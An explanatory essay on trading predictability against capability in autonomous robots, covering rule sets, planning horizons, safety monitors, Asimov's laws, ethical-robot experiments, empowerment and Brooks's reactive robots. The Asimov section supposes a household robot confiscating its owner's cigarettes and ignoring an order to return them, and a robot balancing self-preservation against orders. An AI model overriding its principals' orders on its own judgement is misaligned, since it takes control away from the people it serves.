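# Predictability and capability in rule-based autonomous robots

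## What it means for a robot to be predictable, and what it costs

An autonomous robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and chooses at least some of its own movements. Examples include robotaxis, planetary rovers, warehouse carts and some weapons. People who work near such a robot, or who have to answer for it, want to know what it will do next. The simplest way to make it predictable is to give it a short list of fixed rules, have it look ahead little or not at all, and keep a person close by to give the orders. But when the robot meets a situation its rules don't cover, it either stops or carries on and makes a mistake. Its owners then start asking for a robot that can plan and weigh options, which is usually harder to predict.

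*Predictability* is how reliably a particular observer can say what the robot will do next, given what that observer knows. *Capability* is the range of tasks and situations in which the robot performs acceptably. A *rule set* consists of the explicit conditions that require, forbid or rank a robot's actions. *Judgement* is choosing well where no rule applies, where rules conflict, or where following them would give a bad result.

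An imaginary hospital robot carries medicines from the pharmacy to the wards along a line on the corridor floor. It has two rules: stop if anything is within one metre, and otherwise follow the line. A new porter can quickly learn everything it does. If someone parks a linen trolley across the line, the robot stops a metre short and stays there until someone moves the trolley, because its only rule for moving requires a clear metre. The robot has behaved as predicted, but the medicines haven't reached the wards.

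### Rules, actions and results

People use the word "predictable" for three separate things: knowing a robot's rules, foreseeing its next action, and foreseeing the result in the world. That robot was predictable in the first two senses. The porter knew its rules, and anyone who knew them and saw the trolley could foresee that the robot would stop. But hardly anyone could have said at breakfast that a ward upstairs would get no antibiotics that afternoon, because that depended on where a tired person would leave a trolley.

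To predict the robot's next action, the porter has to know both its rules and what its sensor will register as "anything", which might include a dangling cable or a patch of sunlight on a wet floor. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, observe that even a completely deterministic system is fully predictable only in theory, to someone who has watched it in every possible context. They give two reasons why a prediction can fail: the observer may not have seen enough of the system, or the system may behave randomly. Experience helps only with the first, so a night nurse who has worked beside the robot for a year may predict it better than a porter who read the rules this morning. They also distinguish feeling able to predict a system from being able to, which matters in a corridor because someone who feels sure of what the robot will do is more likely to step in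 front of it.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) is mainly concerned with results and defines predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate measurable outcomes such as performance and safety. Its example is six self-driving systems with the same average score, 62.5%. People can predict where one system will do well just from how winding the road is, and where another will do well just from the fog. Two of the six fail in no simple pattern, and perhaps in no pattern at all. A sensible passenger would therefore care which car they took, and could choose well without foreseeing how it would steer. According to the paper, anticipating every step is impractical and may even be undesirable, since people also want such systems to produce things they could not produce themselves.

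Conversely, a foreseeable action can have a bad result. In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) point out that predictable behaviour can coexist with harmful contact. An arm that swings through the same arc every nine seconds is easy to foresee but can still injure someone standing beside it. The paper also distinguishes predictability from *legibility* and gives a formal measure for each. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the robot's goal expects, and legible if it lets an observer work out the goal. For example, when an assistive arm is holding a cup, legible motion lets the person reaching for it tell whether the arm is about to hand the cup over or set it down.

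### Predictable to whom?

When the delivery robot stops in front of a visitor who has never seen one, it may be giving way, planning a new route or broken, and these look the same from the outside. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) includes this ambiguity in its definitions. An observer has a mental model of the robot, a set of beliefs about its goals and abilities, which may be wrong. The observer also has a limited view, so different activities can produce the same observation. The visitor knows little about the robot and sees only its outward behaviour. The operator in the pharmacy has a screen that shows the route and any fault code. The engineer has the program and the logs, and can probably predict the robot's movements to the centimetre if she also knows about obstacles such as the trolley.

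Logs, though, mostly help explain what a robot has already done. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* discusses a delivery robot that fails to bring its parcel, and treats whether anyone could have anticipated the failure as a separate question from how to explain it afterwards. Different people need prediction and explanation. In *IEEE P7001*, Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe a draft standard from the engineering body IEEE for the transparency of autonomous systems. It has separate requirements for users, bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers, each on a scale from 0 to 5. An investigator wants something like an aircraft's flight recorder, while the user of a care robot would get more from being able to ask it "what would you do if I fell down?" For bystanders, the scale starts with the requirement that people should be unlikely to mistake the machine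 for anything else, which doesn't tell a visitor which way it will turn. *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, from IEEE, confirms that the published standard, IEEE 7001-2021, kept five levels for each group. A manufacturer's claim that a robot is predictable is therefore incomplete unless the manufacturer also says who can predict its behaviour.

### What few rules buy

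Engineers can test a short rule set in full and correct its faults. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a textbook that grew out of a Stanford course, starts its account of robot decision-making with the simplest kind of rule set, the finite state machine. It lists the states a machine can be in and the inputs it can receive, and gives a next state and an output for each pairing. The book's example is a car-park gate with four states (down, raising, up, lowering), five inputs (car detected, car cleared, gate at top, gate at bottom, and a regular clock tick) and three outputs (raise, lower, hold). There are only twenty pairings of state and input, so a tester can check them all in a morning. If the gate does the wrong thing, an engineer can find the faulty entry and change it.

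Predictability also makes blame easier to place. According to *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, liability applies where a different decision could have avoided or reduced a foreseeable risk, and a hospital that bought the two-rule robot can hardly claim that the trolley was unforeseeable. The paper also treats predictability as a precondition of human control and ranks it above performance, though it describes a trade-off between the two. Without that trade-off, the ranking would favour a robot that never leaves its charger, since it is predictable even though it does no work.

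The same gate shows how a set of rules can fail to cover a case. The textbook prints eight of the twenty entries, as a representative selection. One of the other twelve covers a car that arrives while the gate is coming down. If a designer forgets that entry, the gate will behave in that case in a way nobody chose. Rules that do apply can also produce bad results. The one-metre rule will keep the delivery robot stopped in the middle of a fire exit while patients hurry past, because each patient triggers the rule again. Pagliarani and colleagues object more generally that robots that rely on avoiding contact may halt or withdraw so often that they cannot do useful work with people.

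For a related reason, some users lose interest in systems that are too predictable. One online worker told Schuff and colleagues, "If it's too predictable then I wonder what the point of having it is". The worker felt the same about systems that are too unpredictable, and was thinking of racing games and chatbots rather than robots.

### Counting the exceptions

The natural fix is to add exceptions. The hospital might have the robot wait if the obstacle is a person, go round the obstacle if it has been there for two minutes, and turn back and take the other corridor if there is no room to go round. Each of these three exceptions depends on one yes-or-no condition, so the conditions can combine in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways. In general, k conditions give 2^k combinations, so ten give 1,024.

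Testing the exceptions one at a time misses every combination in which two or more apply at once. Of the 2^k combinations, one has no exception applying and k have exactly one, which leaves 2^k − k − 1 untested. That is 4 of the 8 combinations for three exceptions and 1,013 of the 1,024 for ten. In one of those four, a person has been within a metre of the robot for two minutes and there is room to pass, so it is unclear whether the robot should wait or go round. Going round is fine if the person is chatting to a colleague. If the person is lying on the floor, probably neither exception produces what anyone would want.

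The 1,024 cases are situations to check. Many of them can share a rule, and some may never occur. A fixed ranking, in which the highest exception on the list wins, settles every conflict mechanically, and a computer can run through all 1,024 cases quickly. Gammelli and colleagues describe ways to shrink such tables by merging states that behave alike or grouping related ones. In one of their examples, seven states become four with no change in behaviour. They do not think this removes the underlying limits. The number of states can still grow combinatorially with the number of relevant factors, and the machine still has no sensible response to a situation its designer did not anticipate. The ranking is also only as good as the judgement of whoever wrote it months earlier without seeing the corridor.

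The same arithmetic applies to people watching a robot. Sreedharan and colleagues note that if k parts of a robot's model are uncertain, the observer is dealing with 2^k possible models. A porter who has heard of ten exceptions, but doesn't know which of them the hospital has switched on, could be looking at any one of 1,024 robots. The exceptions make the robot somewhat more capable but harder for the porter to predict. The engineer who has the list can predict it much more easily.

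### Planning, and ways to fence it in

Instead of lengthening the list, a designer can have the robot work out the consequences of its actions. The *planning horizon* is how far ahead the robot does this before it acts, measured in time, distance or steps. In the textbook's formulation, the robot looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost, which is the sum of a cost for each step up to the horizon T and a final cost for the state it ends up in.

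Suppose the designer gives the delivery robot a penalty of 1 point for every second it stands still, 2 points for every second it spends off its line, and nothing otherwise. Going round the trolley takes 20 seconds, for a penalty of 40 points. With a horizon of 10 seconds, the penalty is 10 points for waiting and 20 for leaving the line, so the robot waits. Each time it recalculates, it gets the same answer and waits again. With a horizon of 60 seconds, the penalty is 60 points for waiting and 40 for the detour, so it goes round, as it does with any horizon longer than 40 seconds. It can then deliver the medicines without anyone having written a rule about trolleys. But a porter who wants to predict what the robot will do now has to know the penalties and the horizon, and also that the robot calculates as if the trolley will never move.

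Designers usually limit this freedom. *Bounded autonomy* is freedom to choose actions within limits on place, time, task or manoeuvre that people set in advance. For example, a robot may find its own way round an obstacle, but only in the basement and never above walking pace. Its *operating domain* is the set of conditions (roads, weather, hours, terrain) in which it is approved to act by itself. *Human direction* is the orders, approvals or corrections a person gives before or while the robot acts. A porter with a "go round" button would have had the medicines moving in a second, but this kind of help requires someone to be there and paying attention. Sreedharan and colleagues mention early versions of Tesla's Autopilot, whose designers seemed to assume, unrealistically, that a driver could return to full alertness whenever the system ran into something unforeseen.

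A *safety monitor* is a simple, checkable component that overrides a more complex one when the complex one is about to break a stated limit. The old stop rule, reduced to twenty centimetres, could act as a safety monitor underneath a planner. It could still cause surprises. Pagliarani and colleagues warn that a safety filter that acts only at the boundary may intervene abruptly if the planner keeps proposing unsafe motion. They want the fallback to be simple and recognisable once a robot is outside the conditions in which its makers validated it.

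### Between the factory arm and the android

Gammelli and colleagues place today's robots between two extremes, the science-fiction android that can handle any situation and the industrial arm, which typically works behind a fence. The arm is about as predictable as a robot gets. Its program only partly explains this, since a welding robot does not always follow a fixed list of motor commands and may correct its own motion from sensor feedback. Engineers keep surprises out by designing the workspace together with the robot so that everything happens when and where it should. Supervisors step in on the rare occasions when something goes wrong.

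Self-driving cars, camera drones that follow their owner, legged and humanoid robots, and free-flying robots that work in space all fall somewhere in the middle, because their designers can neither list every situation in advance nor count on a person to resolve each one as it comes up. Some of the newest learn from data how to turn sensor readings into movements, so a porter has no list of rules to read. According to the textbook, though, older algorithms are often reused as safety layers or fallbacks around the learned part.

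The hospital could also use the factory's method, leaving the two rules as they are and keeping trolleys out of the corridor. The deliveries would then be nearly as predictable as the robot's movements, as long as everyone remembered not to park trolleys there.

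## Asimov's three laws, on paper and in laboratory robots

The robots in Isaac Asimov's science fiction work wherever people do, in houses, mines and space stations, and the same three laws govern nearly all of them. Asimov first set out all three in "Runaround", a short story published in *Astounding Science Fiction* in March 1942. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a person "or, through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm". The Second Law requires it to obey people's orders, unless an order conflicts with the First. The Third Law requires it to protect its own existence, unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two.

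Anyone who knows the ranking knows which law should win a conflict, but this is of limited help because the robot must still interpret each law. Under the First, it must decide whether something like a surgeon's cut or an unwelcome truth counts as harm. Under the Second, it must interpret the order and choose when two people want different things. Under the Third, it must decide how much wear or risk threatens its existence.

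The clause about inaction is the most demanding, because it requires a robot to predict the harm that will follow if it does nothing. The clause sets no limit on how far ahead the robot must look or how likely the harm must be, so the same law can produce different behavior depending on the robot's planning horizon. A household robot that plans a minute ahead would pull a toddler back from a pond. One that plans thirty years ahead would also confiscate its owner's cigarettes and ignore an order to give them back, because the First Law outranks the Second.

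Asimov built the plot of "Little Lost Robot" on this difficulty. People in the story work for short periods in radiation too weak to hurt them in that time, but the robots keep rushing in to save them, and the radiation destroys the robots. The owners therefore have some robots built without the inaction clause, which stops the rescues but creates a worse problem. A robot could now drop a heavy weight above someone, knowing that it could catch the weight in time, and then let it fall.

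### Two laws in balance

In "Runaround", two engineers on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium, which they need to keep their station habitable. One of them gives the order casually. Speedy is an expensive model, so the manufacturer has made his Third Law unusually strong, and something near the selenium pool is dangerous. He approaches until the danger makes him retreat, retreats until the order makes him return, and ends up circling the pool for hours.

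On a strict reading of the laws, Speedy should have walked to the pool and been ruined, since obedience outranks self-preservation. He circles it because the laws in his brain act as forces that vary in strength and add up. Suppose the order pulls him with a constant strength of 4, and the danger pushes him back with a strength of 20 divided by his distance from the pool in kilometres. The two forces balance at 5 kilometres. An urgent order with a strength of 20 would have brought him to within 1 kilometre. With the original order, doubling the danger would have kept him 10 kilometres away. When the engineers try to drive him home by making the area more dangerous, he settles into a new circle. The First Law overwhelms both forces only when one of the engineers walks out into the lethal heat.

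The engineers know the three laws by heart but don't foresee any of this. They would have needed to know the strength of each law as well as the order. A robot that ranks its rules follows the highest one that applies, while a robot that adds up their strengths can settle on a compromise that satisfies neither of two conflicting rules. Laboratory robots have since used both methods.

### Laws for the people in charge

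In 2009 Robin Murphy, a computer scientist at Texas A&M University, and David Woods, who studied people and automation at Ohio State University, proposed three laws to replace Asimov's. They objected that Asimov made the robot responsible for safety. Legally a robot is a product, and after an accident people look for whoever built it, gave it the wrong instructions or failed to stop it. The First Law also requires a robot to tell people from other things, which robots in 2009 could not do reliably. Murphy and Woods also objected that robots could not follow open-ended speech, but this objection is dated now that language models run some robots under written rules.

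Murphy and Woods's first law forbids people to deploy a robot unless it and the people working with it together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. In practice, this calls for a safety plan, emergency checklists, a recorder like an aircraft's black box, and set responses to likely faults, such as stopping when satellite positioning fails. Murphy and Woods accept that designers cannot foresee each disturbance in detail. But designers can be sure that disturbances will occur, so calling an accident unpredictable does not excuse them.

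The second law is that "a robot must respond to humans as appropriate for their roles". A person's role determines whether and how the robot responds. It might ignore a hacker, ask someone who exceeds their authority to have a superior confirm the order, and warn a person who interferes with police work. In a hospital corridor, it might need to say "excuse me" to a stranger or nod its camera. For the medicine robot, this could mean that the pharmacist may change its route, while a visitor may only make it stop. Staff who know the roles can then predict much of what the robot will do. However, the robot has to recognise who is who, and "appropriate" leaves much to judgement.

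Murphy and Woods's third law requires a robot to have enough autonomy to protect itself, provided that it can also hand over control smoothly. They had in mind robots such as those used by bomb squads, whose operators work with a delayed signal and a poor display, often when tired. A robot that needs permission for every reflex may react too late to protect itself. It is no better for a robot to cope alone until it is stuck and then pass the whole problem to a distracted operator, since such abrupt handovers contribute to accidents. Designers should therefore work out in advance which situations call for a handover, and whether the person or the machine will be faster and better informed in each. Murphy and Woods noted the irony that a robot with more autonomy needs to be better at working with others.

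These laws make it easier to tell who will be responsible for a robot and when control of it will be transferred. They barely help a bystander predict which way the robot will turn, and they were not meant as a program for a robot to run.

### A robot that rehearses its actions

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an ethical robot*, built a robot that ran something close to the First Law. The robot, called A after Asimov, was an e-puck, a small wheeled research robot. It had to cross an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres to reach a goal. The arena contained a "hole" 60 centimetres square, which existed only in software. A second e-puck, H, stood in for a person. H drove straight ahead and swerved to avoid obstacles, but could not detect the hole.

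Every half second, A's control system went through these steps:

1. Take the current position and heading of both robots from a tracking system.
2. List about 30 possible actions, each of which is a point to drive to near the hole or the goal.
3. Simulate the next ten seconds for each action, on the assumption that H keeps going straight at the same speed.
4. Score how dangerous each result is for A and for H.
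5. If H is equally safe whatever A does, keep the actions that are safe for A. Otherwise, keep those that leave H least unsafe.
6. Carry out the best remaining action, and start again half a second later with no memory of the previous choice.

The paper illustrates the scoring with four actions and a person walking towards a hole. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a slow collision and 10 means a fall.

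| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

The person is not equally safe in all four cases, so the robot moves forward and to the right and bumps into them. A robot that minimised only its own danger would have stood still or gone left.

Asimov's inaction clause doesn't limit how far ahead a robot must look for harm. Winfield and his co-authors had to set a limit, which depended largely on computing speed. Their simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate 300 seconds in half a second. That was enough to simulate 30 possible actions for ten seconds each, or only five for a minute each.

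The simulator can determine what the robot does, although an article on Robohub, a robotics website, describes it as a governor that blocks bad actions and does not tell the robot what to do. When the candidate actions cover every place the robot might go, blocking all but one of them amounts to giving an order. The simulator is also much harder to check than a safety monitor with a rule such as "stop at twenty centimetres", because it models two robots and an arena.

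### One robot at risk, then two

On its own, A avoided the hole every time. When H was heading for the hole, A left its route, drove towards H until H's collision avoidance turned H away, and then went on to its goal. Winfield and colleagues report that this worked in every run, but they don't give the number of runs. The test was easy in some respects, because H always swerved when A came close, which a person might not do, and A used a preprogrammed map of the arena, so it could not have responded to a change in the surroundings.

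For the third trial, they added another stand-in, H2, and started both stand-ins at the same distance from the hole. Over 33 runs, A saved at least one of them in 19 (about 58%), including 3 (9%) in which it saved both, and saved neither in 14. Winfield (2014) presents one of these failures in a blog post, *On internal models part 2*, as an example of "really great dithering".

The dithering came from how A chose. In the physical robot, the program treated the scores as pulls and added them together, with one pull towards the goal and a stronger one towards any robot in danger. When H and H2 were in equal danger at equal distances, the pulls towards them were equal, so A steered for both and reached neither in time, much as Speedy got stuck between obeying his order and protecting himself. A also chose afresh every half second, so nothing kept it heading for the robot it had just started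 towards. The rescues happened because of noise in the starting conditions. The robots never started from exactly the same places or at exactly the same moment, so the simulator sometimes flagged H or H2 as in danger slightly before the other, and A went after that one first. If there was time left, it then saved the other.

With one robot at risk, looking ahead had made A more capable, and an onlooker could still predict what it would do. When a second robot was also at risk, A became less capable and less predictable. Even someone who had read the whole program could not have predicted which runs would end in a rescue. A rule such as "if in doubt, save the one on the left" would probably have improved both capability and predictability. Winfield and his co-authors deliberately left out such a rule because they thought it should be based on ethics rather than engineering convenience. Having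 the robot toss a coin and stick to the result would have been fairer, and onlookers could have predicted that it would try to save one of the two, but not which one.

### What a proof can cover

Thirty-three runs are a small sample of what could happen in the arena. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, instead used model checking, in which a computer tests whether a stated property holds in every possible execution of a program. Model checking needs a finite number of situations, so they rewrote the choice rule and replaced the arena with a five-by-five grid that had a hole in the middle. The robot could reach any square in one move. At each step, each of two simulated people had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

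They also replaced the sum of pulls with a ranking. Under the new rule, the robot first keeps the actions with the best outcome for people, then picks from those the ones with the best outcome for itself, and only then compares distance to the goal.

To test the rule by itself, they replaced the grid with four abstract actions. Each action could lead to any combination of four outcomes: a person in the hole, the robot in the hole, a person in a collision, or the robot in a collision. That makes 2^4 = 16 possible combinations for each action and 16^4 = 65,536 for the four together. In every case, the rule chose an action predicted to put a person in the hole only if all the other actions were predicted to do the same. It sacrificed the robot only if every alternative would also lose the robot or would harm a person. The priorities therefore worked as intended for every possible set of predictions.

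On the grid, Dennis and colleagues proved that the robot always reached its target. They also proved that if the robot registered that a person was in danger and that it had a safe path to them, it never later registered that person in the hole. They could not prove that nobody ever fell, because sometimes the hole lay between the robot and the person. The first of the two people never fell, but the second fell with a probability of 0.71875 (23/32). The robot's first move always took it to the far corner, near its goal, and from there the hole blocked its way to the second person. These odds don't carry over from the crude grid to the physical arena.

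The proof leaves out the simulator as well. If the simulator wrongly predicts that someone will turn aside, the robot will apply the rule correctly to a wrong prediction. The rule also judges one action at a time, so it may pick a harmless action that leaves only harmful ones to choose from next. And a strict ranking can give silly results. Dennis and colleagues note that their rule cannot let a robot come a little too close to a person to escape its own destruction. Adding up scores would allow that exception, but the robot could then get stuck as Speedy did.

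*On Proactive, Transparent, and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) describes a ranked rule for NAO robots, which are small humanoids, that includes all three laws. The rule compares two possible tasks first by how far each keeps the person from danger, then by how close each brings the robot to its objective, and finally by how far each keeps the robot from danger. If both tasks keep the person more than 1.5 metres from the dangerous object, the rule treats them as equally good for the person and moves on to the next comparison. Bremner and colleagues avoided merging the measurements into one score because that would have made decisions harder for people to follow and for a model checker to verify.

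Their method assumes that no two tasks score the same on any measurement, which rules out the kind of tie that made the e-puck fail. The assumption is reasonable because real distances are rarely identical. But the robot compares its options again about once a second, so if two people were in nearly equal danger, a small fluctuation in the measurements could still reverse its choice. Bremner and colleagues say that in an unpredictable world, verification can show that a robot acts for the right reasons, but not that it always does the right thing.

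### One principle instead of three rules

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, propose to do without verbal rules, since a word like "harm" means nothing to a robot until someone translates it into things the robot can sense. In its place they put *empowerment*, which measures how much difference an agent's actions could make to what that agent senses later. Formally, the empowerment of an agent in situation r is

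E(r) = max I(A; S | r)

where A is the action, S is what the agent's sensors register afterwards, and I is their mutual information, meaning how much one reveals about the other, in bits. The maximum covers every possible way of choosing actions, so the formula measures what the agent could do, whatever it actually does. If every action has a certain result, the value is simply the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart.

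If a nurse in the hospital corridor can reach eight different places in her next few steps, her empowerment is 3 bits. If the medicine robot parks across a doorway and leaves her only four, her empowerment falls to 2 bits, and if the robot traps her in a corner, it falls to 0. A robot that acts to keep her empowerment high will stay out of the doorway, even without a rule about doorways.

Salge and Polani use three versions of empowerment, which roughly match the three laws. For the First Law, the robot keeps the person's empowerment high. For the Second, it maximises the influence of the person's actions on what the robot senses, which keeps the robot within reach and responsive. For the Third, it maximises its own empowerment, which drops to zero if the robot breaks.

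In one of their simulations, a laser beam that is harmless to the robot blocks a person's way. If the robot stands in the beam, the person has more places to go, so the robot's best position is in front of the laser, but only when the person is close enough to walk through. A list of rules would include this behavior only if someone had thought of lasers when writing it. They also describe a computer-game companion controlled by a mixture of the measures. When enemies threatened both the companion and the player, the companion first got itself out of danger, because the player could survive more damage, and then killed the enemies.

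The principle is short, but the robot's behaviour is still hard to predict. An onlooker needs to know what the robot is programmed to assume about people. In another simulation, Salge and Polani changed only the assumption about where a person was likely to walk, and this changed both the robot's own empowerment around that person and the places it would prefer to be. In a version of the game where the player could shoot the companion, the companion kept out of the line of fire when it treated all the player's actions as equally likely. It was less inclined to flee when it was programmed to assume that the player meant well. The onlooker also needs to know how much weight each of the three measures carries. A companion that maximised only its own empowerment did not follow the player into a narrow corridor, where it would have had fewer ways to move, but it went in when the programmers added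 a measure that linked it to the player. Because the robot's behaviour depends on the balance of three quantities, it is hard to predict for much the same reason as Speedy's.

Like the inaction clause, Salge and Polani's method also sets no limit on how far ahead the robot should look. They call this time horizon the method's central free parameter. Opening a stairwell door for a confused patient gives the patient more options over the next ten seconds, but within ten minutes it may lead to a fall that takes nearly all of them away. Looking further ahead also takes much more computation, because with five possible actions at each step, there are 125 sequences of three steps and 9,765,625 of ten.

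A robot's next action is therefore easier to predict from a ranked list, provided that the observer knows what the robot expects to happen. An engineer can test such a list exhaustively, as Dennis and colleagues did. Empowerment is more useful in situations that nobody listed. The version that replaces the Second Law could also help people predict a robot after some practice, because it rewards the robot for reacting in the same way each time a person does the same thing. People could then learn to steer it with gestures. But it rewards only consistency, so a robot that always rolls left when its owner waves to the right scores as well as one that rolls right, and the owner has to find out which way theirs rolls.

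## Robots that react without planning ahead

Winfield's rescue robot and Salge and Polani's empowerment method both work out the results of an action before the robot takes it. In the 1980s Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built robots that mostly skipped this step and reacted to what their sensors were registering. He was arguing against an older approach whose best-known robot was Shakey.

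### Shakey and its plan

The Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California worked on Shakey from 1966 to 1972. Shakey was a rack of electronics on wheels, with a television camera, a range-finder and whisker-like touch sensors. A large computer controlled it by radio. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) reprints the project's reports, which describe a world of six rooms and a hallway. Shakey's model of this world consisted of 170 logical statements about such things as which room each box was in and which doors were clear.

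In one experiment, Shakey had to block a particular door with box 2. A planning program called STRIPS searched for a sequence of actions that would leave the door blocked in the model, and found this one:

1. Go to the door of the "mystery room", whose contents the model did not list.
2. Go through it.
3. Cross to the door of the next room, where box 2 is.
4. Go through that door.
5. Push box 2 in front of the door to be blocked.

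Shakey's plan was complete before the robot moved. A second program, PLANEX, checked after each action whether the rest of the plan would still work. To test it, the researchers put an extra box in front of the second door in the mystery room. Shakey's camera detected the box, and a vision program measured it, named it box 3 and added it to the model. PLANEX then rerouted Shakey through another room, using the door that Shakey was about to block. The researchers wrote this account before they carried out and filmed the experiments.

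Anyone with the printout could read Shakey's planned actions step by step before it moved. But the printout was only as reliable as Shakey's model of the room. To keep the model accurate, SRI's researchers kept most surprises out of the room, as the designers of a factory arm's workspace do. The boxes had plain red, grey or white faces, the floor tiles had no markings, and the overhead lighting cast almost no shadows.

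Shakey was also slow. In *Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017), Edward Feigenbaum guesses that it never covered a kilometre in its working life. According to Brooks, in *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), robots of this type spent most of their computing time on perception and on building the model, not on planning. He adds that Shakey's surroundings hardly ever changed. Some experiments included a "gremlin", a person who secretly moved a block, but usually only once in a run of many hours, whereas people in a hospital corridor cause dozens of unexpected changes an hour.

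### Allen, layer by layer

Gat (1998) recalls in *On Three-Layer Architectures* that when Brooks began, most researchers divided a robot's control system into sensing, planning and execution. In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, Brooks (1986) divided it into behaviours instead. Each layer connected sensors to wheels and produced a complete, if limited, robot. His first robot of this kind, Allen, was about 43 centimetres across and had a ring of twelve sonar sensors.

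The bottom layer kept Allen away from things. It treated each sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away, which weakened with the square of the distance. A wall that pushed with a force of 1 at two metres would push with a force of 4 at one metre and 16 at half a metre. Allen added up these forces and, if the total was large enough, drove in the direction it pointed. A separate halt reflex stopped the robot if it was moving forward and something was directly ahead. With this layer alone, Allen stood in an open space until someone approached, and then moved away. Two people could herd it through a doorway or between rows of disk drives, so they must have been able to predict its movements fairly well.

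The second layer made Allen wander. About every ten seconds it picked a random heading, added the pushes from nearby obstacles, and steered in the resulting direction. The third layer used the sonar to find a distant place that looked reachable and steered Allen toward it, tracking progress by how far the wheels had turned. This heading replaced the random one, but the pushes still steered Allen around anything in the way.

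A higher layer overrode a lower one by replacing its messages for a set time. For example, the wandering layer's motor commands replaced those of the bottom layer. The bottom layer kept calculating, and its commands got through again as soon as the replacements stopped. In Brooks's later robots, a replacement lasted only 0.08 seconds, so a higher layer had to keep sending messages to stay in control. If that layer crashed or ran late, the robot went back to wandering or avoiding obstacles.

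In most of Allen's design, the more complex part overrode the simpler one, whereas a safety monitor does the opposite. The exception was the halt reflex, which kept working unchanged under all three layers. Allen ran for several hours without hitting anything, though Brooks admits the people around it were careful to move slowly.

Allen could still get stuck. If a sonar error put its goal on the far side of a wall, Allen drove towards the wall until the push from the wall roughly cancelled the pull of the goal, then stopped. Asimov's Speedy circled his pool for the same reason. After a few seconds, another part of the program detected that Allen was idle and looked for a new place to go. This got the robot moving again, but it abandoned the original goal.

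### Brooks's case against the model

*Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) mainly argues that "the world is its own best model". The world is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot that senses the right things often enough doesn't need an internal copy that can go wrong. Brooks's example is Herbert, a robot that took empty drinks cans from people's desks. The part of the program that found a can drove Herbert up to it but sent no message to the arm. The arm began to move when sensors on the wheels showed that Herbert had stopped, and the hand closed whenever something broke a beam of infrared light between its fingers. The program did not require the can to be on a desk, so a person could hand one to Herbert, whereas Shakey would first have needed a new statement in its model.

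The other argument concerns engineering. Brooks's team tested the bottom layer thoroughly and then never altered it, so each new layer was added to a robot that already worked. Brooks also says these robots were easy to debug, because anyone could see at a glance what they were doing wrong.

Seeing what a robot does wrong is easier than seeing why. Brooks writes that it is sometimes hard to point to one event or one place in the system as the cause of an action. He also concedes that nothing guarantees that a combination of simple parts will produce useful behaviour, and in 1990 he listed getting more than about a dozen of them to cooperate as an unsolved problem. He did not reject models altogether. One of his later robots, Toto, built a map of landmarks, and the historical review *Intelligence without Representation* quotes his reply to critics that partial models of the world were always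 allowed.

Brooks also adopted the economist Herbert Simon's idea that complicated behaviour may come from a complicated environment rather than a complicated program. The designer can then keep the program short, but this doesn't make the robot much easier for an onlooker to predict, because the onlooker has to foresee the complications in the environment instead.

### Short rules and surprising paths

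Valentino Braitenberg, a neuroscientist, described imaginary machines that react without planning in his book *Vehicles* (1984). Two of them have a pair of light sensors at the front and a motor for each rear wheel, and differ only in their wiring. More light on a sensor makes the motor wired to it run faster. In the first vehicle, each sensor drives the wheel on its own side, so a lamp on the left speeds up the left wheel and the vehicle turns right, away from the lamp. In the second, the wires cross, so the vehicle turns towards the lamp, accelerates and hits it. Braitenberg called the first behaviour fear and the second aggression.

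An onlooker who thinks the second vehicle is angry will correctly predict the collision. If someone switches off the lamp, the onlooker might expect the vehicle to search for it, but the vehicle will roll to a stop. Braitenberg argued that inventing such a machine is much easier than working out its mechanism from outside. With several lamps in the room, or another vehicle carrying its own lamp, even someone who knows the wiring would have trouble predicting the path.

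Chris Langton's "ant", which dates from 1986, moves on an endless grid of white squares and follows two rules. On a white square, it turns right, makes the square black and moves forward one square. On a black square, it turns left, makes the square white and moves forward one square. Its first four moves take it round a two-by-two block and back to where it began. That square is now black, so the ant turns left. The pattern soon becomes irregular and stays that way for about 10,000 steps. Then the ant settles into a cycle of 104 steps that carries it away diagonally for ever.

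Few people who read the two rules would guess any of this. Yet the ant's moves involve no chance, so someone who knows the rules and the starting grid can always work out its next step. They have no shortcut to the ten-thousandth step and must work through all the earlier ones, though a laptop can do this in a fraction of a second.

### What undecidability does and doesn't imply

Some questions about such systems are *undecidable*, which means no general method can answer them. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. In 2002 Anahí Gajardo, Andrés Moreira and Eric Goles showed that Langton's ant can carry out any computation if it starts on a suitable pattern of squares. So no procedure can answer every question of the form "will the ant ever reach this square?"

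The proofs assume unlimited memory or an endless grid, and a real robot has neither, so they apply less to robots than they may seem to. A robot with n bits of memory can be in at most 2^n states. If it runs without chance or any input from outside, it must return to an earlier state within 2^n steps and then repeat itself. In principle, an engineer could answer any question about what it will ever do by running through the states. In practice, there are usually too many. Ten bytes of memory allow 2^80 states, about 1.2 × 10^24, and a computer that checked a billion of them a second would need some 38 million years.

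Turing's result also rules out only a general method that works for all programs. A designer is responsible for one program, and doesn't need a general method to show that it sends a halt command whenever the sonar detects something directly ahead. Undecidability therefore doesn't excuse a manufacturer whose cart runs into someone.

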